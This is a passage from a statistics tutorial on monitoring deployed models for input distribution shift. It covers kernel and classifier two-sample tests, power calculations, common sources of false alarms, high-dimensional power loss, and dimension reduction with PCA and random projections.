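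In their experiments, no single test was always best, but in most settings at least one did well, which is the argument for f-Agg. Even under the most favourable smoothness assumption, the smallest divergence the test is guaranteed to detect shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The test may do far better in practice. The Hockey-Stick test came out of work on auditing privacy and on checking whether a model has forgotten deleted data, so a team that wants to use it for monitoring should first try it on its own inputs.

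### A decision procedure

The right kernel depends on what the team knows about the change it wants to detect and how many observations it has. The sample sizes below are rough judgements because no study has established exact cutoffs.

1. **The scale of the change is known.** Fix one bandwidth before looking at the window. For a general drift in brightness or a similar average, use several times the median distance. For a new cluster, use approximately its radius.
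2. **There are past examples of the change**, such as photographs from the last camera replacement. Choose the bandwidth or train a deep kernel on those examples by maximising J. The current window then goes entirely into the test, with no need to split it, provided the reference images in the test are also new to the kernel.
3. **Nothing is known, and each sample has up to about a thousand observations.** Use MMD-FUSE or MMDAgg on all the data. A single test with the median bandwidth is acceptable for coarse changes, but its silence says little about fine ones.
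4. **Nothing is known, and each sample has several thousand images.** A deep kernel with a split becomes a serious competitor to FUSE. Compare the two on simulated changes before choosing.
5. **The change may occupy a small part of the data and make it much denser.** Add a Hockey-Stick test or f-Agg to the simulation.

This is the same simulation used earlier to find the sample size. It should include at least one coarse and one fine change, since a kernel tuned on only one may fail to detect the other. The team then has to commit to one test or run each of several at a reduced significance level. Running several on every window without that reduction and acting on any alarm would raise the false alarm rate, as the naive procedure does.

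## Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new

Instead of choosing a kernel, an analyst can train a domain classifier to tell reference inputs from recent ones. If the inputs have not changed, no classifier can do better than guessing on cases outside its training data, so one that does is evidence of a shift. This is called the classifier two-sample test (C2ST). Jerome Friedman introduced the idea in 2003, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyzed its statistical power and tried it with neural networks.

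### The procedure

The test takes equal numbers of reference and recent inputs:

1. Label the reference inputs 0 and the recent inputs 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Score the held-out cases and count how many the classifier assigns to the correct sample.
5. Compare that count with guessing. If nothing has changed, it follows the binomial distribution for that many tosses of a fair coin.

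Suppose the classifier is right on 116 of 200 held-out photographs, an accuracy of 58%. Guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√200), or 3.5 percentage points. The result is 2.26 standard deviations above chance, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.012 (0.014 from the exact binomial distribution). The monitor raises an alarm at the 0.05 level. The test is one-sided because a shift makes the samples easier to separate.

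Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to distinguish machine-learning conference papers on different subjects. At a significance level of 0.01, it detected the difference in all 500 trials for all five pairs of subjects. A full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. When both samples came from the same subject, the classifier test raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

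### How many held-out cases the test needs

Let the classifier's true accuracy be 1/2 + ε, and let n now be the number of held-out cases. The test rejects when the observed accuracy exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z is 1.645 for a significance level of 0.05. Under a real shift, the observed accuracy is approximately normal around 1/2 + ε, with variance (1/4 − ε²)/n. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore

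power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²))

For 80% power, the expression inside Φ has to equal 0.842. Solving for n gives

n = ((z/2 + 0.842 √(1/4 − ε²))/ε)²

If the true accuracy is 55%, ε is 0.05 and n is ((0.822 + 0.419)/0.05)², or about 616. The number falls quickly as the accuracy rises:

| True accuracy | 52% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases for 80% power | 3,860 | 616 | 152 | 36 |

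These counts cover both samples, and the training data come on top.

A classifier with 55% accuracy may be the best possible. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) relates the best achievable accuracy to the total variation distance, the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of inputs. With samples of equal size, the best accuracy is 1/2 plus half that distance. If a tenth of the recent photographs come from a new camera and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.1, so no classifier can exceed 55%.

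The binomial comparison needs more photographs than necessary to detect a change like this. An ideal classifier would assign the new camera's photographs to the recent sample and all others to the reference. With 66 held-out photographs from each sample, it would typically assign about seven to the recent sample, all correctly. That is an accuracy of 55%, only 1.2 standard deviations above chance. But if the labels were random, all seven would come from the recent sample less than 1% of the time. A permutation test that reshuffles the held-out labels accounts for how unlikely this is, and it reaches 80% power with these 132 photographs, whereas the binomial comparison needs 616. As Cheng and Cloninger (2019) point out in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, the test also takes little compute, because reshuffling the labels doesn't change the classifier's scores and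 the classifier doesn't have to be retrained.

A flexible classifier can find subtler differences than a simple one, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. Suppose there are 800 cases. By the power formula, a simple classifier that reaches 55% accuracy after training on 200 cases has 79% power on the remaining 600. A flexible one trained on 400 cases would have to reach 56% accuracy for about the same power on the remaining 400.

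### What to use instead of accuracy

A real classifier's scores for ordinary photographs scatter around 0.5, so it misclassifies about half of them by chance. Accuracy gives these near-random guesses the same weight as confident, correct answers.

In an invented example, the held-out part has 100 reference and 100 recent photographs, ten of them from a new camera. The classifier gives these ten a probability of 0.99 of being recent and all the others a probability close to 0.5, half of them above it. It is then right on 50 reference and 55 recent photographs. The table compares three statistics for these scores:

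| Statistic | Value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Difference in mean logits | 0.46 | 0.001 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen recent case scores higher than a randomly chosen reference case. It is the rank-sum statistic rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning chance. It uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot reflect how far the ten photographs' scores are from the rest. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for 0.99 and 0 for 0.5, so averaging logits gives the ten confident answers a large weight.

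When a shift moves all the scores slightly, the AUC has much more power than accuracy. If the scores are normally distributed and their mean moves a little, accuracy needs about 57% more held-out cases than the difference in means to reach the same power, while the AUC needs only about 5% more. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) similarly finds that, for a linear classifier and normal data, the power of a test based on accuracy closely follows the best achievable power but always stays below it. The AUC is a safer choice than the mean logit if the classifier sometimes gives extreme scores to odd inputs, since a few such scores can dominate an average.

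Cheng and Cloninger's test uses the difference in mean logits between the two samples. A well-trained classifier's logit estimates the log density ratio, so this difference estimates the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). In their experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, the test outperformed accuracy-based network tests and compared well with some MMD tests.

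*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) introduces DetectShift, which averages the estimated log density ratio over only the recent held-out cases to estimate KL(Q‖P). It gets the p-value by permuting the old/new labels of the held-out cases. If some true labels arrive later, the same method can separate a change in the inputs from a change in their relation to the true labels, because the divergence between the joint distributions is the sum of the divergences for these two changes.

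### The kernel inside the classifier

Liu and colleagues show that these classifier tests are very close to MMD tests with a kernel built from the classifier's output. Suppose f(x) is the classifier's logit for input x and the kernel is k(x, y) = f(x)f(y). If the two samples have mean logits a and b, the three average similarities in MMD² combine to a² + b² − 2ab, so the MMD is |a − b|, the difference in mean logits. For the test based on accuracy, the kernel is 1/4 if both logits are positive and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the distance between the accuracy and one half, so 55% accuracy gives an MMD of 0.05.

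Neither kernel is characteristic. Each reduces an input to one number, and the test compares only the averages of that number, so it can detect only differences that the classifier learned from the training part. A deep kernel keeps many learned features and finds the best combination of them on the test part. Liu and colleagues attribute its higher power in their experiments to this. The classifier's permutation step is faster, though, because it takes time proportional to the number of cases rather than to the square of that number.

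### Recovering the data lost to splitting

With a window of 200 recent photographs, an even split between training and testing leaves only 100 of them for the test. A random forest can use all 200. It averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. For each photograph, about a third of the trees were trained without it, and the average of their predictions serves as its held-out score, called the out-of-bag score.

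Out-of-bag scores depend on one another because each case helps train the trees that score the others, so the number of errors does not follow a binomial distribution. The hypoRF test of Hediger and colleagues reshuffles all the labels many times and compares the out-of-bag error under the original labels with the errors from the reshuffles. An implementation should refit the forest for every reshuffle, since the scores depend on the labels used in training.

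In one simulation by Hediger and colleagues, each sample had 300 cases and 200 features. In the second sample, 20 features took only whole numbers but kept the same mean and variance, much as if a laboratory had begun rounding its results. The hypoRF test detected this change in almost 40% of runs, more often than a random forest test that split the data into training and test sets. Three kernel tests detected it in barely more than the 5% of runs expected by chance. Kernel tests did better when the change was mostly in the relations between features. Hediger and colleagues also derived an out-of-bag test that needs no permutation, but in one example it had 61% power, compared with 100% for the test that split the data.

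Cross-fitting works with any classifier and uses every case for both training and testing. The analyst divides the pool into, say, five folds, trains on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. For a related family of tests of conditional hypotheses, *MATCH* (2026) proves that cross-fitting has more power than a single split to detect small changes in large samples.

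Cross-fitted scores also depend on one another, which can make the binomial comparison fail badly. As an extreme example, suppose 100 reference and 100 recent cases are held out one at a time, and the "classifier" ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. Holding out a case leaves its sample one short, so the classifier always predicts the other label and gets 0% accuracy over the 200 cases, even if the inputs have not changed.

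Repeating the whole cross-fitting for each reshuffle gives a valid p-value. With five folds and 199 reshuffles, this takes 1,000 training runs, which is practical for a logistic regression but not for a large network. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) replaces the reshuffles with a normal approximation for a cross-fitted rank-sum statistic. The approximation requires a stable training procedure, which roughly means that the classifier's scores barely change when one training case changes.

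Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, train on all the data, average the log-odds of the estimated class probabilities over one sample, and retrain for every reshuffle. Overfitting raises the statistic for the reshuffles as well, so the comparison is fair, as with MMD-FUSE. Another version uses the variance of the estimated probabilities, which should all be nearly equal if nothing has changed. When only the correlations between features changed, with 100 features and 100 cases per sample, their test with a support vector machine (a standard classifier) had more power than MMD or the accuracy tests. They chose the support vector machine and the random forest because these did best among the classifiers they tried, whereas a monitor has to fix its classifier before seeing the window.

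Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023) built a network that helps junior doctors in Glasgow judge from chest radiographs whether a feeding tube is in the right place (*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*). To check for shifts without labels, they reduced the network's internal representation of each image to a few numbers, computed out-of-bag drift probabilities with a random forest, and applied a KS test. The p-value was 0.41 for images from the usual equipment and below 0.001 for images from another manufacturer's equipment. For a network trained on patients aged 62 to 76, p-values were also below 0.001 for younger or older patients. The result was borderline for images from the emergency department, where the mean p-value fell from 0.52 to 0.05.

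The network's own AUC for tube position fell in all these shifts, so the alarms coincided with worse performance. The p-values for unchanged images are close to 0.5, the average for a valid test, but they do not establish the monitor's false alarm rate at the 0.05 level. The standard KS threshold assumes independent values, and out-of-bag scores are not independent, so a permutation threshold would be safer.

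### How the test goes wrong

Accuracy is misleading when the two samples differ in size. With 2,000 reference and 200 recent cases, a classifier that labels every case "reference" is right 91% of the time, so comparing its accuracy with 50% would trigger an alarm every time. Comparing it with 91% removes the false alarms but hides real changes, because an ordinary classifier labels a case "recent" only if it is more likely than not to be recent. Here, that requires a type of case to be more than ten times as common in the recent sample as in the reference sample. If emergency patients rise from 20% to 40% of cases, even the ideal classifier still labels every case "reference". The warning sign is an accuracy equal to the larger sample's share of cases, with no cases labelled "recent".

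Hediger and colleagues prove that when the samples are unequal in size, no test based on this ideal classifier's decisions can detect every change, however much data there is. They fix this by moving the cut-off from 1/2 to the recent cases' share of the training data, here 0.09, and averaging the two samples' error rates. The ideal classifier then assigns emergency patients to the window. It correctly classifies 40% of recent cases and 80% of reference cases, for an average of 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The AUC and the difference in mean logits do not use a cut-off.

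Having photographs of the same patient in both the training and held-out parts causes false alarms. If all of a patient's photographs belong to one sample, the classifier can learn to recognise the patient and recall the label. Suppose 40% of the held-out photographs show a patient who also appears in the training part, and the classifier recognises all of them. Its accuracy is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, even if nothing has changed. Reshuffling the held-out labels one photograph at a time does not correct this. Splitting by patient reveals the error, because the accuracy drops to about 50%. Drozdov and colleagues kept patients separate when they trained and tested their tube-position network. As before, the reshuffles should also keep each patient's photographs together.

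Overfitting to the training part reduces power but does not cause false alarms, as long as the held-out cases play no part in training. When the classifier overfits, training accuracy is near 100% while held-out accuracy is near 50%, and a simpler classifier may then find a shift that the flexible one missed. Tuning on the held-out cases does cause false alarms, just as choosing a kernel on the test data does. Choosing the settings by cross-validation within the training part avoids this problem. The analyst can detect such a leak by running the whole procedure, including tuning, on pairs of clean samples and checking whether the rejection rate is well above 5%.

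A classifier can also separate the samples by an irrelevant difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this when they used two-sample tests to evaluate image generators. On raw pixels, the tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generators left a checkerboard pattern. The tests ranked the generators more usefully when run on features from a network pretrained on natural photographs. Such features can still contain traces of an image's origin. In the tube-position network, the equipment manufacturer, the patient's age and the hospital department together accounted for about 20% of the variance in the internal representation.

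Monitoring data can contain many incidental differences that let a classifier tell old inputs from new. A hospital's archive may store the reference images as PNG files while new ones arrive as JPEGs, and a classifier can learn to recognise the compression. A timestamp or running case number separates any reference sample from any later one. Because the samples do differ in these ways, rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, but the alarm isn't evidence that the patients or cameras have changed. These differences can also hide such a change, because if a classifier already separates the samples perfectly by file format, learning anything else would barely improve it.

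The usual sign of an artefact is an accuracy close to 100% from the first day, even with a few dozen cases. Another is that a small classifier does just as well when given only metadata, such as file sizes and image dimensions. To check, the analyst can remove dates and identifiers, decode, resize and compress both samples in the same way, and retrain. If the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, the alarm probably came from differences in the files. Before dismissing the alarm, the analyst should find out which version of the images the deployed model receives. If the model was validated on uncompressed images and now receives compressed ones, the compression is an input shift and may affect the model's accuracy.

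## Why tests lose power when inputs have many dimensions

A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and an embedding usually has hundreds. Gretton and colleagues proved that the error in estimating the MMD is of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions, where n is the size of each sample. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that many people have wrongly concluded from this result that the MMD is well suited to such inputs. A test has to distinguish the MMD from zero, so an equally accurate estimate becomes less useful if the true MMD shrinks as dimensions are added. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the true value is 0.5, but it hides a true value of 0.02.

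For the MMD, testing whether the value is zero is harder than estimating it, so a good estimate does not imply a good test. The opposite assumption is natural because it holds for a Gaussian mean, where estimating is harder than testing.

### A fair comparison across dimensions

Whether power falls with dimension depends on how the change grows with dimension. Suppose P is a Gaussian centred at the origin, with variance 1 in every coordinate, and Q is the same Gaussian with its mean moved. In one dimension the mean moves to 1. In d dimensions it could move to (1, 0, ..., 0) or to (1, 1, ..., 1). Two 2012 papers led by Gretton made different choices without justifying them. In an experiment in one paper, the mean moved in every coordinate, and power fell only slowly with dimension. In the other paper, the mean moved in only one coordinate, and power fell fast.

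Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q constant as the dimension grows, because it measures how much evidence one observation from P gives, on average, that it came from P and not Q. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every coordinate and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, moving the mean from the origin to (1, 0, ..., 0) gives 0.5 in any dimension, so the problem is equally hard in that sense. Moving it to (1, 1, ..., 1) gives d/2, which is 5 in ten dimensions and 500 in a thousand. In the second case each added coordinate carries new evidence, so a test can keep its power just because the change is growing.

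### The MMD between two Gaussians

For these Gaussians the MMD has an exact formula. Since σ now stands for the spread of the data, let γ be the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel. The average similarity of two observations from the same sample is (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2). Across the samples, the average is smaller by a factor of exp(−Δ²/(2(γ² + 2σ²))). Therefore

MMD² = 2(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2) × [1 − exp(−Δ²/(2(γ² + 2σ²)))]

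For small x, 1 − exp(−x) is approximately x, which gives

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

The median heuristic picks a bandwidth proportional to σ√d, because the squared distance between two observations averages about 2σ²d. With γ = σ√d, the factor (1 + 2/d)^(d/2) is close to e, and

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (σ²(d + 2)e)

When the mean moves by one standard deviation in one coordinate, the values are:

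| Dimensions | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMD² | 0.031 | 0.0036 | 0.00037 |

The test loses far more power with a smaller bandwidth. If γ stays at 3σ, which is about right for ten dimensions, MMD² falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ in 100 dimensions and below 10⁻⁴⁴ in 1,000. Almost every pair of observations is then so far apart that its kernel value is close to zero, whether the two come from the same sample or different ones. The noise in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so in 1,000 dimensions the test rejects hardly more often than it would by chance.

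With a larger bandwidth, MMD² still falls as d grows, but only as a power of d. At a bandwidth of 10σ√d and 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.00001, some 37 times smaller than in the table. The smaller value does not weaken the test, because the noise shrinks by nearly the same factor.

In simulations with the mean at (1, 0, ..., 0), Reddi and colleagues found that power fell with the dimension d at every bandwidth they tried, and that the median heuristic did best. In a second case, they used a Laplace kernel on coordinates drawn from independent Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Power again fell at every bandwidth, but bandwidths of order d or d² gave higher power than the median heuristic.

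Their calculation suggests why. The kernel is exp(−D/γ), where D is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. D grows in proportion to d, while the Euclidean distance used in the median heuristic grows only as √d. When one of 100 coordinates shifts by the scale of the Laplace distribution, MMD² is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if γ is √d times that scale and about 0.001 if γ is d times that scale. Computing the median with the kernel's own distance would avoid most of this loss.

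MMD² shrinks even faster with dimension when the change is in variance. Reddi and colleagues gave one coordinate four times the variance of the others, which keeps the divergence at about 0.8 in any dimension. With the median heuristic, MMD² then falls as 1/d² instead of 1/d.

### How much power is left

MMD² alone does not determine power, since its noise also changes with dimension. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, worked out the power itself for changes in the mean. When every coordinate has variance σ² and the coordinates are uncorrelated, it is approximately

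Φ((nS/√8 − 1.645√d) / √(d + nS)), where S = Δ²/σ²

at a significance level of 0.05. When d is large this is close to Φ(nS/√(8d) − 1.645), so the sample has to grow as √d to keep the same power. The bandwidth does not appear in the formula. The proof covers bandwidths well above the median distance, and simulations support the same result at the median.

Ramdas and colleagues also show that the energy distance and a test designed only for differences in means have this same power. For Gaussian data with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, they prove that no test can do better in the worst case if only the length of the shift is known. The loss therefore comes from having to search d directions for a change that lies along one of them, not from a defect of the kernel.

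A test aimed at the kind of change that occurred can have much more power. The table compares the MMD test with separate, Bonferroni-corrected tests of each coordinate's mean, using 50 observations per sample. In every column, the mean has moved by one standard deviation in total.

| Dimensions | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 95% | 54% | 14% |
| Separate tests, shift in one coordinate | 99% | 94% | 84% |
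| Separate tests, shift spread over all coordinates | 69% | 14% | 6% |
| Observations per sample for 80% power, MMD test | 30 | 79 | 231 |

The MMD test has the same power however the shift is spread across the columns. Separate tests on each column are more powerful than MMD when a faulty laboratory instrument shifts one column of a patient record, but less powerful when a change in the population shifts every column slightly.

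### Means and variances of single coordinates

Tests lose even more power in high dimensions when the change is something other than a shift in the mean. If the coordinates are only weakly related, the distances between pairs of observations all become nearly equal. With independent normal coordinates, the standard deviation of these distances is about 22% of their mean in ten dimensions and about 2% in 1,000. Over such a narrow range, a Gaussian kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, so the MMD depends mostly on average squared distances, which depend only on the means and variances of the coordinates.

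Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove that permutation tests using the energy distance, or the MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel, can lose power when inputs have many dimensions. They assume weak dependence between coordinates, a kernel bandwidth proportional to the square root of the dimension, and many more dimensions than observations. The tests then respond mainly to the sum of squared differences in means across coordinates and to the total change in variance, in which increases in some coordinates can cancel decreases in others. When both quantities are small enough and the samples grow more slowly than the dimension, power is no higher than the significance level. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, reach the same conclusion about the energy distance.

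This is consistent with the theorem that a Gaussian kernel is characteristic. The MMD is still above zero for any change, but in high dimensions the part that comes from anything other than means and variances becomes too small to detect with a modest sample.

Zhu and Shao simulated samples of 70 and 30 points in 500 dimensions. In one simulation, the reference coordinates were normal, and a growing share of the second sample's coordinates took only the values −1 and 1, which kept the mean and variance the same. The Gaussian, Laplace and energy tests gained no power as that share grew. A version of the energy distance that adds up absolute differences over the coordinates did gain power. It equals the sum of the energy distances for the separate coordinates, so it responds to any change in a coordinate's own distribution.

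This version misses changes that affect only the relations between coordinates, such as the one in age and insulin use. That is a drawback in low dimensions, but in high dimensions the ordinary tests mostly miss those changes too. Zhu and Shao simulated coordinates of 0s and 1s in which every second one copied its neighbour. Each coordinate kept its distribution, and all the distance and kernel tests lost much of their power. In another simulation, every third coordinate recorded whether the two before it were equal, so each pair of coordinates kept its joint distribution and only triples changed. The theory predicts that the tests do no better than chance in that case, and the simulation results matched.

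Zhu and Shao also compared the tests on real recordings, using 10 to 60 from each class. All the tests easily distinguished strawberry purees from other purees by their spectra. The version based on absolute differences had the highest power on electricity use by kitchen appliances and on earthquake records. They therefore recommend it as a first test for changes in individual coordinates. Chakraborty and Zhang instead propose a distance that can detect changes in the joint distribution of small groups of coordinates, with computation that grows only linearly with the dimension.

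### When the data lie near a low-dimensional surface

The pixels of a photograph are strongly related. Neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, and a few factors, such as the camera angle, the lighting and the object's shape, determine much of the image. The number of these factors is the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Geometrically, the images lie on or near a surface of that dimension, called a manifold.

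Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that when data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the power of a kernel test depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of pixels. Let r be the intrinsic dimension and G the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the surface. For smooth densities, the sample size they require is proportional to G^(−(2 + r/4)). Halving G multiplies the sample size by about 5 if r is 1 and by 128 if r is 20, so the test still needs many samples when the intrinsic dimension is high. Cheng and Xie suspect that the full MMD estimate needs fewer.

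In their experiment, they rotated an image of a handwritten 8 by angles between 0 and 90 degrees, with a different distribution of angles in each sample. When they increased the image size from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 pixels, or from 100 to 1,600 dimensions, power stayed about the same. The comparison is fair by the standard of Reddi and colleagues because the angle determines the image, so the divergence between the samples is the same at every size. Unlike the extra coordinates in the Gaussian example, which each added independent noise, the extra pixels show the same rotation in finer detail.

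Real photographs also contain noise that differs from pixel to pixel. The theory still holds if this noise moves an image off the surface by a total distance at most comparable to the bandwidth. With moderate noise added to the rotated digits, the test kept its power at four of the five fixed bandwidths but lost much of it at the smallest.

When intrinsic dimension is low, the best bandwidth can also be much smaller than the one the median heuristic gives. For the clean rotated digits, the best bandwidth was about 20 per pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, while the median heuristic gave about 70. Cheng and Xie found a similar pattern with a subtler change to the MNIST digits, where 2.5% of the second sample came from one cluster of similar 1s. With about 6,000 images in each sample, a bandwidth of 25 per pixel gave a clearer rejection than the median heuristic's 93. They ran this comparison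 on a single draw of the data, so it doesn't estimate power.

A bandwidth below the median distance can therefore help with images but leave a test on weakly related features with little power. The distances between reference inputs roughly indicate which case applies. If nearly all lie within a few per cent of the median, the data behave like the Gaussian example, and a small bandwidth is a poor choice.

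### Classifier tests

Dimension affects a domain classifier during training, when the classifier has to find the direction of the change. After that, the number of held-out cases needed to detect the change depends only on the classifier's accuracy.

Suppose the mean again moves by one standard deviation in one coordinate. The best possible classifier is 69% accurate in any number of dimensions. A simple classifier might assign each new case to the sample with the nearer training mean. With 50 training cases from each sample, sampling error in the d coordinates pulls the estimated direction of the shift away from the true one. This classifier's accuracy is about 66% in ten dimensions, 59% in 100 and 53% in 1,000. The binomial test then needs about 56, 195 and 1,600 held-out cases, respectively, for 80% power.

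A classifier that selects a few features, such as a shallow decision tree, would suit this change better, as the separate tests did. It would do badly on a small shift in every coordinate.

Low intrinsic dimension also helps classifiers. According to *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022), earlier work showed that the size of the neural network and the amount of training data a test needs depend only on the intrinsic dimension. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) proves a similar result for tests that use a case's nearest neighbours to estimate the probability that it belongs to the second sample. For n cases with intrinsic dimension r, the right number of neighbours is n^(2/(2 + r)), so 1,000 cases call for about 32 neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and 3 on a ten-dimensional one. Since r is usually unknown, the method runs the test for every possible value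 of r, with a Bonferroni correction. Even with the correction, the smallest detectable difference shrinks at the same rate as data accumulate.

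## Reducing inputs with PCA, random projections and autoencoders

A test loses much of its power when it searches hundreds of directions for a change that lies along only a few. Analysts therefore often reduce each input to a few dozen numbers before testing. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, reduced colour images from 3,072 numbers each to 32.

A reduction fixed beforehand cannot create a shift. If the reference and recent inputs have the same distribution, so do their reduced versions, and a valid test keeps its false-alarm rate. A reduction can hide a shift, however, because it can lower the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions and never raises it. It therefore improves a test only if it removes more noise than evidence of the shift.

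### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the reference inputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first K directions and replaces each input, reference or recent, with its K coordinates along them. Rabanser and colleagues found that 32 directions accounted for roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10 photographs.

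These components describe how the reference inputs varied, and the next change need not lie along any of them. Suppose an analyst records the average red and green brightness of each photograph. Each has a standard deviation of 10 in the reference, and their correlation is 0.98, since a well-lit photograph has more of both. PCA then gives two components:

- brightness, (red + green)/√2, with variance 198
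- colour balance, (red − green)/√2, with variance 2

Brightness accounts for 99% of the variance, so an analyst who uses PCA to keep 95% of it will discard colour balance. If a new camera then adds 1 to every red value and subtracts 1 from every green value, colour balance shifts by one standard deviation. Brightness, the sum of the two values, stays the same in every photograph, so no test on it can detect the change, however many photographs it uses.

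The table shows the approximate number of photographs needed per sample for 80% power at the 0.05 level, for this change and for one that adds 1 to both colours. The numbers are for normal data and a test on the difference between the samples' means.

| Tested numbers | Red up, green down | Both up |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness component | Never detected | 1,550 |
| Colour-balance component | 16 | Never detected |
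| Both components | 760 | 1,550 |
| Both components, whitened | 20 | 1,910 |
| Red value alone | 1,570 | 1,570 |

Whitening means dividing each component by its standard deviation in the reference data. Without it, a test based on distances between photographs responds almost entirely to brightness, and the noise in brightness hides a change in colour. Whitening gives every component equal weight, which greatly increases the test's power when the change lies in a low-variance component and reduces it somewhat when the change lies in a high-variance one.

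Badea and colleagues showed that a monitor can miss changes in the components it discards. They tested a chest X-ray classifier whose internal representation has 1,024 numbers per image, of which their monitor kept 64 whitened components. All 30 tests raised an alarm when they moved the representation in directions built from the 1st, 8th, 32nd or 64th component, or in a random direction. When they chose a direction outside the 64 components, none of six tests raised an alarm, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.87.

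### Testing the low-variance components

PCA is usually used to keep the high-variance components, but for monitoring it may be better to discard them and test the rest, as Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014) argue in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*. Their argument concerns changes unrelated to the structure of the data, such as a sensor that fails and returns noise. Such a change is equally likely to fall in any direction, and a shift of a given size is easier to detect in directions where the inputs normally vary little.

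The Bhattacharyya distance measures how detectable a change is, and equals Δ²/(8σ²) for a normal component with standard deviation σ whose mean moves by Δ. In the red and green example, colour balance has a larger distance than brightness for 94% of the directions in which the mean could move. Colour balance is also more sensitive to a rotation of the data, which changes the relation between the two colours. A rotation of 10 degrees nearly doubles the standard deviation of colour balance and lowers that of brightness by 1.5%.

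Kuncheva and Faithfull tested the idea on 35 datasets with windows of 50 cases. They simulated faults by shuffling some features' values among the cases or by swapping whole columns. Shuffling, like the faulty database join described earlier, leaves each feature's distribution intact. Their statistic groups the cases of one window into three clusters and measures how far the other window's cases lie from the nearest cluster. Compared with using the raw features, it separated changed from unchanged windows significantly better when they discarded the principal components holding the first 90% or 95% of the variance, and worse when they kept every component.

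Both faults break the relations between features. Low-variance components are most sensitive to this kind of change, so the experiment favours them. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) works out more cases for two correlated normal variables and partly supports the rule. The low-variance component is more sensitive if one mean changes, one variance increases or the correlation changes. If one variance decreases, the high-variance component is more sensitive, unless the correlation is above about 0.87. If both means change, the more sensitive component depends on the direction of the change, as in the table.

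*Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) turns these results into an algorithm that selects components by the expected change and the correlations in the reference data, rather than by variance. The reference data may also have several normal states, for example when a clinic uses several cameras. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) studied data that moved between normal states and found that the low-variance components were still the most sensitive to change. Accounting for the states improved detection, most of all in those components.

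Photographs may be a harder case, since their lowest-variance components probably contain mostly fine pixel noise. A test on those components might respond strongly to a new compression setting but barely to a new group of patients. Kuncheva and Faithfull leave open whether their rule holds for data with very many dimensions, such as brain scans.

### Random projections

A random projection needs no fitting. The analyst multiplies every input by the same K × D matrix of random numbers, where D is the number of values in each input. If the entries are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/K, each of the K results for an input x is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/K, so their squares add up to ‖x‖² on average. The same holds for the difference between two inputs, so the projection preserves squared distances on average. The typical relative error in a squared distance is √(2/K),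 which is 25% for K = 32, whatever the value of D.

Rabanser and colleagues used a sparse random projection, which is faster to compute. Each entry of the matrix is +√(v/K) or −√(v/K), with probability 1/(2v) each, and otherwise zero. Here v is presumably √D, because the paper's stated value of 1/√D would make the probabilities exceed 1. With v = √D, about 98% of the entries are zero for their colour images.

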